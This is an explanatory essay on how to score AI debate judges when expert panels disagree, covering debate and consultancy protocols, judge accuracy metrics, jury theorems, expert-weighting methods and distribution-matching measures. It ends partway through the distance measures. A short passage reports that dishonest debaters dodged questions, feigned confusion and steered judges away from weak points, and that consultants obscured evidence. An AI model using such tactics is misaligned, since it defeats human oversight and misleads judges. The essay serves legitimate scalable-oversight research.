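# Scoring AI debate verdicts when experts disagree: panel majority or full distribution of opinion

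## How AI debates are judged and what happens when there is no answer key

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or another AI model, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how a person or a weaker model can give accurate feedback to a system that knows more or reasons better. Debate helps the judge find flaws in an answer because an equally skilled opponent wins by pointing them out.

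Most experiments on debate use questions with a known right answer and score the judge by how often the verdict matches it. Many of the questions people most want help with, in ethics, policy and strategy, have no such answer, so it is unclear what researchers should compare the verdict with.

### Two debaters and a judge

In the original version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training rewards each debater only for winning. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

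Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which puts Bob ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will come too late for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bali wins, and the judge never hears about beaches or the weather in February. Alice would also have lost if she had switched to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. If the debaters are good enough to choose their strongest arguments, one short exchange can also be evidence about all the arguments they didn't make.

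The scheme rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false answer needs supporting claims, some of which will also be false or misleading. The honest debater only has to find one of these flawed claims and press on it until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Exposing a false claim proved harder in early practice than in theory. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between humans that they ran at OpenAI in 2019, in which dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the judge away from the weak part of their case.

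Experiments with language models use a simpler game. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned each debater one of two answers instead of letting it choose. The debates ran for three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words per argument. In a sequential debate, the second debater sees what the first has just written and gets the last word. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried both arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found no significant difference in how well the judges did.

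Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge, who then decides. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, without telling the judge when. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which a person rates one system's output and nobody argues the other side. When humans played the consultant, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

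Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A judge who half of the time hears only the wrong side should do worse than one who always hears both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still compares debate with consultancy, and with showing the judge only the answer, as ways of producing reward labels for a stronger model.

### Scoring a verdict when the answer is known

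Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measured it with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. With debate, human judges got 88% right and model judges 76%. With consultancy, the figures were 78% and 54%, and with no help they were 60% and 48%.

Kenton and colleagues extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models as the only judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with answering the question alone, debate helped most judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but on other tasks it helped a little or not at all.

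The models in those two studies are now old. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy barely changed it (51% before, 49% after). Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

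All these experiments score verdicts by comparing them with an answer key, and the researchers choose questions for which the key is hard to dispute. Khan and colleagues kept only the questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly and rated unambiguous. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with "clearly one right answer" for anyone who understood the problem. While writing the dishonest side's case for several promising questions, they noticed that the question was underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable. Choosing questions this way makes sense for testing whether judges can spot a lie, but it excludes questions on which informed people disagree.

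Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They imagine a protocol in which the AI system picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. This judge would look very accurate even though it provides no oversight, because current models mostly pick the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so over 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems.

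Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much a system gains by arguing for the truth. The experimenters run the protocol once with the system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the system argued for. The score is then

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

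If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying system with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. A score of zero would mean that lying persuades the judge as well as honesty does. In a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model, both runs produce the same transcript, so the score carries the same information as the judge's performance, but in consultancy it does not.

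Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version of the score based on squared errors instead of logarithms. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on the format, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. A judge working alone scored about 1.24, so on this measure talking to a consultant was worse than no help. This was a small demonstration with one weak judge, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

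Both measures need someone to say which answer is true, because otherwise nobody can count the correct verdicts or tell which of the two runs was honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that some protocols may do well in their tests only because the tests come from domains with known answers. They also suggest that quality ratings could, in principle, replace "true" and "false", but someone would have to supply the ratings.

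Win rate, which is how often a judge picks a particular debater's answer, can be calculated without an answer key. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) relied on it in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* for debates about subjective questions, where they could not compute judge accuracy. It measures how persuasive a debater is, but not whether the judge was right to be persuaded.

### Why some questions have no answer key

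Whether a government should adopt a policy depends partly on a forecast of what the policy will do, and to whom, and partly on a judgement about how much each effect matters. Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the policy, and no later observation will show that one of them weighed the effects wrongly. Ethical questions often depend almost entirely on this second kind of judgement. Strategic questions are difficult for a different reason, which is that we see only what followed from the option somebody chose, and a good decision can turn out badly.

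Other tasks are hard to score because nobody has precisely defined success. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. Evaluating the result requires some human judgement and would be very hard even for an expert.

A controversial question can still have an answer key. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports how often judges were right in debates on contested COVID-19 claims, which is possible because those claims are factual.

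Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, remarked early on that one could easily believe it works for telling a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog and doubt that it works for complex moral questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, because if one existed, one could train a model on it directly. But without such a source, there is no way to measure whether a debate reached the right answer. The essay also predicts that people will keep disagreeing about which actions are good even in reflective equilibrium, meaning the views they would hold after correcting their biases, learning the relevant facts and thinking for as long as they liked. If that is correct, more expertise and more time will not always produce an answer key.

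For experiments, it suggested picking questions on which the experts in a field already agree, and accepting their answer as "only approximate truth". An expert panel extends this to questions on which experts may disagree. The researcher asks a group of experts the debate question, with the same possible answers, and uses their replies as the answer key. It makes sense to collect the replies separately and before the experts see any transcript, so that the debaters cannot influence the key as well as the judge. When the experts all agree, scoring works as it does with a known answer, except that the key could be wrong. When they disagree, the researcher has to decide how the disagreement affects the score, and the options depend partly on what kind of verdict the judge has given.

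### Single-pick and graded verdicts

A single-pick verdict names one winning answer, while a graded verdict divides weight between the answers, for instance 70% for one and 30% for the other. Researchers can get a graded verdict in three ways.

One option is to ask the judge to state a confidence. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study gave their answers as confidences between 5% and 95%, and these were informative. When the researchers excluded verdicts below 75% confidence in one version of the experiment, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges got 94% of those right. But the form of the question matters. Carro and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick a statement and then rate their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100. Someone with no idea which statement is true should give each a probability of 50%, but might well enter 0 or 10 on that scale. A researcher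 who wants probabilities has to ask for them or find a way to convert the ratings.

Another way, when the judge is a model, is to run it repeatedly on the same transcript and count how often it picks each answer. This only works if the model's output varies from run to run, and researchers often suppress that variation. In their 2025 paper, for example, Carro and colleagues set their proprietary judges to temperature 0, which makes output as repeatable as possible. They did use repetition with the debating models. They asked each model each question five times, recorded its most common reply as its stance, and separately measured how much the replies varied.

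The remaining way to get a graded verdict is to use several judges and report how their votes split, for example three to two. Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. In 2026, Carro and colleagues pooled human judges' verdicts by vote, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They reduced each set of votes to one winning answer instead of reporting the split.

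Any of these methods can produce a figure of 60%, but its meaning depends on the method. If a judge states 60% confidence, the figure describes how sure that judge is. If a model reaches the same verdict in 60% of repeated runs, it describes how stable the model's output is. If five judges vote three to two, it describes how the panel split, and each judge may still be completely certain.

### Ten experts who split six to four

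Suppose two AI systems debate whether a government should adopt a certain policy, and a panel of ten experts has answered the same question. Six say it should and four say it should not. This panel can supply three different answer keys.

The first option is to use the panel majority's answer as the key. Most of the panel chose "adopt", so the researcher treats it as correct and marks a judge who picks "reject" as wrong. If the judge gives a graded verdict, the researcher can score whichever answer got more weight, or score the probability the judge put on "adopt". The key doesn't reflect the size of the majority, so it would be the same if the panel had split nine to one.

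The panel distribution keeps each side's share of the panel, so the key is 60% "adopt" and 40% "reject". The researcher scores a verdict by how close it comes to those shares. A graded verdict of 60 to 40 matches perfectly, and one of 90 to 10 is too lopsided even though it favours the same side as the panel. A single-pick verdict is awkward to score against this key because the researcher has to treat it as 100 to 0.

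The response set contains every answer that the experts consider reasonable. To build it, the researcher must also ask the experts which answers a competent colleague could choose, because an expert who chose "adopt" may still consider "reject" reasonable. If the experts on each side consider the other answer reasonable, the set contains both, and a judge can pick either without error. If nearly all of them, including most of the four who chose "reject", say on reflection that only "adopt" is reasonable, the set may contain that answer alone. The researcher also needs a rule for how many experts must accept an answer before it is included. Two panels that both split six to four can therefore produce different response sets.

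## The case for scoring against the panel majority

When six of ten experts say the government should adopt a policy, a researcher who treats "adopt" as the correct answer assumes that the question has a right answer and that the six are more likely to have found it than the four. These assumptions are sensible for many disputed questions. For example, whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in a particular region is a matter of fact, even if economists disagree and the data are poor.

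The panel majority is also easy to use because it gives each question one correct answer. Researchers can calculate judge accuracy or the agent score difference as they would for a factual question, and compare the results with earlier experiments.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his result as the first and simplest of a family of theorems about how a group's reliability depends on its size.

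Condorcet's version has a group vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It makes two assumptions about the voters:

- Competence: each voter picks the correct answer with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half.
- Independence: given which answer is correct, one person's vote carries no information about anyone else's.

It follows that a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority than a smaller one, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For $n$ voters, the probability of a correct majority is

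$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they outnumber the rest.

If 11 experts are each right 65% of the time, the chance that at least six of them are right is about 85%. A majority of three such experts would be right 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 99.9% of the time. The majority is right more often than each expert because the errors are scattered among them, so it is rare for more than half to be wrong about the same question.

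The competence assumption matters because when experts are wrong more often than right, the majority is less accurate than a single expert. If each of the 11 experts is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time.

The restriction to two answers matters too. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* recounts that Condorcet tried to extend his method to three or more options and found that doing so can easily lead to contradictions. Suppose a panel is choosing between adopting a policy, rejecting it and running a pilot. One majority may prefer adopting to a pilot, another a pilot to rejecting, and a third rejecting to adopting, so every option loses to another. Most debate experiments avoid this problem because they offer the judge only two answers.

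### How likely the majority answer is after a split vote

The 85% figure is the chance, before anyone votes, that the majority will be correct. After the vote, the researcher can use the margin to estimate that chance more accurately.

Suppose the 11 experts vote 7 to 4 for "adopt". If "adopt" is correct, seven experts were right and four were wrong, and the probability of those particular votes is $0.65^7 \times 0.35^4$. If "reject" is correct, the probability is $0.35^7 \times 0.65^4$. Dividing the first by the second shows how strongly the vote favours "adopt":

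$$\frac{0.65^7 \times 0.35^4}{0.35^7 \times 0.65^4} = \left(\frac{0.65}{0.35}\right)^{3} \approx 6.4$$

If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 6.4 to 1, or a probability of about 86%, even though "adopt" received only 64% of the votes. (The 86% is close to the 85% above by coincidence.)

| Vote among 11 experts | Share for the majority answer | Probability that it is correct |
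|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 55% | 65% |
| 7 to 4 | 64% | 86% |
| 8 to 3 | 73% | 96% |
| 9 to 2 | 82% | 99% |

The four votes against "adopt" cancel four of the seven for it, leaving a margin of three. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right depends only on that margin. A panel of 1,000 such experts would usually split about 650 to 350, and its majority would almost certainly be right. The 35% dissent reflects how hard experts find the question, not a 35% chance that the majority is wrong.

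This is a serious problem for using the panel distribution on a factual question. After a 7 to 4 vote, a judge who understood all this would put 86% on "adopt", but a researcher scoring against the distribution would mark that verdict down for being too far from 64%. For the ten experts who split six to four, the margin is two, so the judge's figure would be 78% and the panel's 60%.

### Weighting experts by reliability

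Real experts are not equally good, and a simple vote ignores this. If researchers knew how often each expert was right, they could multiply the odds as before, using a different figure for each person. Suppose one expert, who is right 90% of the time, says "adopt", and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say "reject". The odds in favour of "adopt" are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

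"Adopt" therefore has an 80% chance of being correct, although it lost the vote two to one.

The difficulty is finding out how reliable each expert is without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published a solution in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had each assessed the same patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic and had often disagreed. The method needs raters who have all worked through many cases, and it goes back and forth between two unknowns, the correct answers and the raters' error rates:

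1. Begin with the votes. If seven of 11 experts chose "adopt" on a question, provisionally give "adopt" a 64% chance of being correct there. Do this for every question.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were right and estimate each expert's error rates from them. An expert who mostly gives the answers that look likely to be correct gets low error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every question, so that reliable experts count for more.
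4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, let $T_{ik}$ be the probability that $k$ is the correct answer to question $i$, and let $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ be the probability that expert $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. Step 2 sets $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ to the share of cases with true answer $k$ in which expert $j$ said $l$, counting each case in proportion to $T_{ik}$. Step 3 then computes

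$$T_{ik} \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,x_{ij}}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the answer that expert $j$ gave to question $i$, and $p_k$ is how common answer $k$ is overall.

Separate error rates for each true answer are useful in medicine, where a cautious doctor may often call a healthy patient ill but rarely call an ill one healthy. In debate experiments, the two answers are often labelled A and B, and A on one question is unrelated to A on the next. In that case, it makes more sense to estimate a single accuracy for each expert.

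The method still produces a key with one correct answer per question, but it also estimates how likely each answer is to be right. It requires a larger survey, because it cannot estimate anyone's reliability if the panel answers only one question.

### A debate experiment scored against accepted facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, gives an example of scoring against one accepted answer when people disagree strongly. It tests whether AI debate can move people with firm views towards the truth about COVID-19 and climate change.

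For the COVID-19 part, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. They chose 68 of them as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. A person counted as sceptical if they believed the virus was man-made and thought vaccines and masks were ineffective.

Each judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One claim was that pregnant women with the virus are at increased risk of severe illness. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, the judge answered again. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, who could quote from a collection of accurate and misleading articles, but the judges saw only the arguments.

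Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics. Debate also improved calibration, the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. On the COVID-19 claims, debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2% for judges with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptical ones, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.13).

The human judges in the COVID-19 debates had all taken part in the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues picked 51 of the 68 to continue, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better, which could account for some of debate's lead. Debate also led with AI judges, where this problem doesn't arise. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, as the judge, it led by 19 percentage points. Models told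 to adopt a human judge's background and beliefs reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without such a persona.

The researchers accepted only claims with specific facts they could verify in reliable sources, and rejected vague or outdated ones. They did this because they were looking for claims on which a person's existing beliefs might lead to the wrong answer, and they could only tell that this had happened if something other than opinion settled the claim. They left harder judgements, such as whether a piece of content is satire or propaganda, to future work.

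The study illustrates why a spread of opinion is sometimes a bad answer key. The researchers recruited sceptics as half of the judges, so using the judges' own opinions as the key would have rewarded verdicts for repeating the mistakes that the debates were supposed to correct. The key came from checkable sources instead of a vote. A panel majority can stand in for such sources only if the experts are likely to be right and don't all err in the same direction.

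### Experts who make the same mistakes

Experts in one field went to similar universities and read the same journals. If an influential study is wrong, many of them will be wrong together, so their votes are not independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence, the two premises on which most such theorems rest, are fundamentally in tension. Experts who share evidence tend to err together, so their votes are not independent given only the truth. If we instead take one question at a time and hold fixed the evidence that everyone has seen, the rest of each expert's error may well be independent of the others'. But on some questions the shared evidence is misleading, and the competence premise fails on those questions because the typical expert is more likely to be wrong than right.

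Suppose that, in the earlier example, the shared evidence is misleading on one question in five. Each expert is right 25% of the time on those questions and 75% of the time on the others, so the average is still 65%. The majority of an 11-person panel is now right 78% of the time instead of 85%. Adding more experts barely helps, because larger panels get nearly all of the misleading questions wrong and can't do better than 80% overall. The margin also becomes much less informative. The majority answer is 78% likely to be correct after a 7 to 4 vote and only 80% likely after a unanimous one, whereas with independent errors a unanimous answer would be 99.9% likely to be correct.

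Dawid and Skene's method does not fix this, because it also assumes that errors are independent. It estimates each expert's reliability from how well they agree with the others. If most of the experts have learned the same mistake, the method will rate them as reliable and the few who know better as unreliable.

Someone who favours the majority can reply that 78% is still better than one expert's 65%. A researcher can also choose experts with different training, or have them discuss disputed cases until they agree or confirm that they differ. Most importantly, any answer key that comes from the same panel contains the same mistake. If nine of ten experts have been misled, the panel distribution puts 90% on the wrong answer, and scoring against it rewards judges for doing the same. I think this last reply is right, but it doesn't justify the probabilities in the table above, which assume that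 experts err independently.

### Narrow majorities

The key ignores the size of the majority, so a judge loses as much for disagreeing with 51 experts out of 100 as for disagreeing with 95. But the 51 to 49 result would have reversed if two of the majority had changed their minds, and it might have reversed if the panel had included slightly different people.

If 100 experts each had a 65% chance of being right, independently of one another, a 51 to 49 majority would have a 78% chance of being correct. But a vote that close would occur only about once in 400 questions. When one does occur, it is more likely that the experts know much less about this question than about others, or that the question has no single right answer. In either case, the majority answer is not much better than a coin toss as an answer key.

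Researchers who score against the majority can require a larger majority, such as two thirds, and drop the questions that fall short. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which all their annotators agreed. Dropping questions this way removes the most contested ones, which are the reason for having a panel.

Scorers can instead keep every question and give partial credit. After a 7 to 4 vote, a verdict for the majority answer would earn 0.86 and a verdict for the other answer 0.14. These scores are the estimated probabilities that each answer is true, not the panel's vote shares, and they are only as good as the assumptions about the experts' accuracy and independence.

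An imperfect key can also be good enough for comparing judges. Suppose the majority is right on 85% of questions, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. A judge who is always right will score 85%. One who is right 90% of the time will score 78%, because the judge matches the key when both are right and when both are wrong. A judge who is right 70% of the time will score 64%. The 20-point gap in accuracy between the last two judges shrinks to 14 points in their scores, but the better judge still scores higher. The comparison becomes unreliable if one judge shares the experts' mistakes and another does not, because the first gets credit for repeating them.

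### Minorities who know more than the majority

Sometimes the people who know the answer are outnumbered. The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people say yes when asked whether it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Counting votes favours this common mistake, and weighting votes by confidence may not help, because the people who are wrong can be just as sure as those who are right.

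In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

It works because the two groups have different information. People who think Philadelphia is the capital have little reason to expect disagreement, so they predict that nearly everyone will say yes. People who know about Harrisburg also know how tempting the mistake is, and they too predict a lot of yes votes. Suppose 65% say yes and predict on average that 85% of people will, while the 35% who say no predict 70%. The average prediction for yes is then

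$$0.65 \times 85\% + 0.35 \times 70\% \approx 80\%$$

Only 65% said yes. "No" received 35% of the votes when people had expected about 20%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

Prelec and colleagues show that this rule finds the best answer under what they call reasonable assumptions about voters, and that choosing the most popular or most confident answer fails under the same assumptions. They tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the auction prices of artworks. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. These reductions are relative, so most of the majority's errors would remain. If a majority vote got 20 questions in 100 wrong, the method would get about 16 wrong.

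The method's one practical advantage over Dawid and Skene's is that it works on a single question. A researcher with a panel of ten experts only has to ask them, in addition, how they expect their colleagues to answer. If the six who chose "adopt" expected 80% of their colleagues to agree, and the four who chose "reject" expected 70% to choose "adopt", the average prediction for "adopt" was 76%. Only 60% actually chose it, so the key would switch to "reject".

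Defenders of the majority can accept this as an improvement to their own view, since it still aims at one correct answer and changes only how the votes are counted. They can add that it was designed for cases where a minority knows something the majority doesn't. Such cases may be less common among specialists who have all read the same literature than in a crowd answering questions about state capitals. Of the four tests, the one with dermatologists is closest to an expert panel, and even their diagnoses could be checked against correct answers.

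On contested subjects such as politics and the environment, people may adjust their predictions about other people to fit their own answers, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research. The method relies on honest predictions, so a panel with strong loyalties could give it poor data.

### When the question is partly about values

Prelec and colleagues suggest that their rule could be used for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit, but it is less clear what its result would mean there. If four of ten experts reject a policy because they care more about its effect on the poor, and the other six underestimate how many of the panel feel this way, "reject" will be surprisingly popular. That would reveal a mistake about the panel's opinions, but it wouldn't show that the four were right about the policy. Dawid and Skene's method has a similar problem. Over many policy questions,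 it would give the same four high error rates because they kept disagreeing with the other six, even if all ten made identical forecasts.

One reply is to divide the question. The researcher can ask the panel how the policy would affect employment, prices and poverty, use the majority answer for each forecast, and leave the choice between those effects to some other procedure. This keeps Condorcet's argument where it is most likely to apply, but the majority no longer provides an answer key for the original question of whether the government should adopt the policy.

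Another reply is that the majority's verdict is worth predicting even if it is wrong. Governments and companies often give questions like this to a committee, which votes and acts on the result. If an AI debate is meant to replace the committee because experts are slow and expensive, it is useful to know how often the two would reach the same verdict, and scoring against the panel majority measures this. On this defence, though, a high score shows only that the debate can substitute for the panel. A judge who reasoned better than the experts would lose points whenever that led to a different verdict from the majority's.

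## The case for scoring against the full spread of expert opinion

When judges are scored against the panel majority, the four experts who wanted to reject the policy don't affect any judge's score. Scoring against the full distribution counts their answers. People who favour this think the split among experts contains information about the question that a majority vote discards.

Most of the arguments and nearly all of the evidence come from natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text. Researchers there pay annotators to label sentences as, for example, offensive or sarcastic, then use the labels to train and test models. The annotators are usually crowd workers hired online, not experts, and none of the studies below scored the judge of an AI debate.

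### Disagreement as information

For a long time, researchers treated disagreement between annotators as noise and removed it with a majority vote. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) criticized this practice for relying on an "antiquated ideal of a single correct truth". They proposed asking many people to label the same sentence and keeping all the labels to measure "the range of reasonable interpretations". They also claimed that only mathematics has absolute truths, and that truth in other fields has more to do with what people agree on than with anything else. Scoring against a panel's spread requires only the weaker claim that some questions have more than one defensible answer.

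*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which describes the method that grew out of this idea, adds that researchers often miss disagreement because they hire too few annotators to see it or take a vote that hides it.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreements very often persisted even with more ratings and different amounts of context. They concluded that tests should require models to capture "the full distribution of plausible human judgments".

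Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the term "human label variation" to "disagreement", which implies that two views cannot both hold. A question such as whether a comment is toxic can have several plausible answers, and a majority vote keeps only one. She accepts that a majority vote makes sense for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, and she counts slips of attention as errors, not variation. She found that most papers proposing new ways to learn from varied labels still tested their models against a single label.

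Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep differing labels as data rather than merge them. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak and strong versions. Weak perspectivists collect many opinions but reduce them to one label by vote or discussion. Strong perspectivists keep every label through training and testing, as scoring against the panel distribution requires. One of their aims is to avoid systems that repeat a majority group's opinion as if it were objective advice.

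Basile and colleagues extend the argument to expert work. They cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which the raters' agreement on tumour grade had a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The example is weaker than it looks, since pathologists who disagree about a tumour may simply find it hard to grade, in which case some of them are wrong.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, apply a similar idea to the behaviour of AI systems. They call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group if it gives each answer as often as the group does. If 60% of the group would say "adopt", the model would say "adopt" in 60% of its replies. They recommend comparing whole distributions instead of average responses. They also present initial evidence that standard alignment training may make models less pluralistic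 in this sense, which is a reason to suspect that AI judges will be more one-sided than a panel.

These ideas remain influential. In a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two sets of opinion-survey questions that researchers now widely use to check whether models reproduce a population's answers.

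### A hundred answers per question

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Most of the items came from SNLI and MNLI, two standard datasets for natural language inference. The rest came from αNLI, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for what happened between two events.

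Some of the original disagreements arose only because the sample was small. One SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the five original annotators said it followed that she was listening to music. When Nie and colleagues asked a hundred people, 93 said she might or might not be. The majority answer changed for 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items.

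Other disagreements persisted. For another item, people read a description of a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise and judged whether the person was "falling to safety". Fifty said this was definitely correct and fifty said it was neither correct nor incorrect.

These figures exaggerate how common splits are, because Nie and colleagues deliberately chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changed majorities amount to about 4% and 5% of the full sets they chose from.

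To keep out careless workers, they mixed in items with near-unanimous answers and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of those right. They then asked a separate group of 100 people to label 200 items from each collection. On a distance scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap), the two groups' answers were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average. The majority answer was less stable, changing on 14% of the MNLI items. This is a good argument for using the panel distribution when the majority is narrow.

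But a split can recur even when only one answer is defensible. If researchers asked another hundred people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, about the same share would get it wrong.

Nie and colleagues also tested the leading language models of the time. The models matched the majority label about 90% of the time on the items with the most human agreement and about 50% of the time on those with the least. Improving on the contested items would therefore mostly have meant guessing which label had narrowly won. None of the models' predicted distributions came close to the distribution of human labels. On the MNLI items, they did no better than giving each label a third of the weight.

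The models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *SHALA-LLM* (2026). The gap may persist, judging by the title of a recent paper on a different task, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026).

### Measuring how far a verdict is from the panel

To score a verdict against the panel distribution, a researcher needs a measure of the distance between them. Here $p_k$ is the share of the panel that chose answer $k$, and $q_k$ is the weight the verdict gives that answer. In the running example, the panel is 60% "adopt" and 40% "reject", and a verdict might assign them 90% and 10%.

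**Total variation distance** adds up the differences and halves the sum:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$$

Total variation distance is the amount of weight that would have to move to turn the verdict into the panel's split, here 0.3. Manhattan distance is twice that, or 0.6. Under both measures, a verdict that is twice as far off loses twice as much.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses **squared error**, which adds up the squares of the differences and so penalizes large errors disproportionately. The 90 to 10 verdict is three times as far from the panel as a 50 to 50 verdict, so its penalty is nine times as large.

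**Cross-entropy** is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = -0.6 \ln 0.9 - 0.4 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.98$$

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes a judge for giving very little weight to an answer that some experts chose, and the penalty is infinite if the judge gives that answer no weight. When the panel is split, even a perfect verdict scores above zero, which makes scores hard to compare across panels. A judge who matches a 6 to 4 panel exactly gets 0.67, while one who gives the same 60 to 40 verdict on a 9 to 1 panel gets 0.55, a better score for a worse match. Subtracting the lowest possible score for each panel solves this and gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) explains KL divergence as the expected extra surprise from using the model's distribution in place of the human one. Because the subtracted amount depends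 only on the panel, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) treats the two measures as closely related.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** avoids the infinite penalty by comparing the panel and the verdict with their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p + q)$, instead of with each other:

$$JS = \frac{1}{2} KL(p \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2} KL(q \,\|\, m)$$

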